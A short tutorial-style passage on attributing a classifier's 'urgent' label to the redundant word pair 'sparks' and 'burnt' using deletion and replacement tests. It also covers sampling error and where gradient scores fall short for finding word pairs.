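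The deletion results have no sampling error, because the company tested every set and the model's probabilities for a fixed text do not vary. The replacement results do have sampling error, so the company should report their 95% intervals, which are 64% to 95% for the high-scoring words and 3% to 30% for the random ones. It can report that the model relied on "sparks" and "burnt" as a pair for the label "urgent", that either word was enough without the other, and that both the deletion and replacement results support this. It should add that "kettle" had no noticeable effect. These results do not show how the model treats other messages, or whether gradient scores would identify the right words in them.

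In this case the company could have found the pair without gradients, since 12 words form only 66 pairs. Gradients are more useful in a long prompt, where testing every pair would take too many runs. Testing the 20 highest-scoring tokens singly and in pairs takes 210 runs. But redundant words can have gradients close to zero, and the check will miss a pair if either word is not among the 20.
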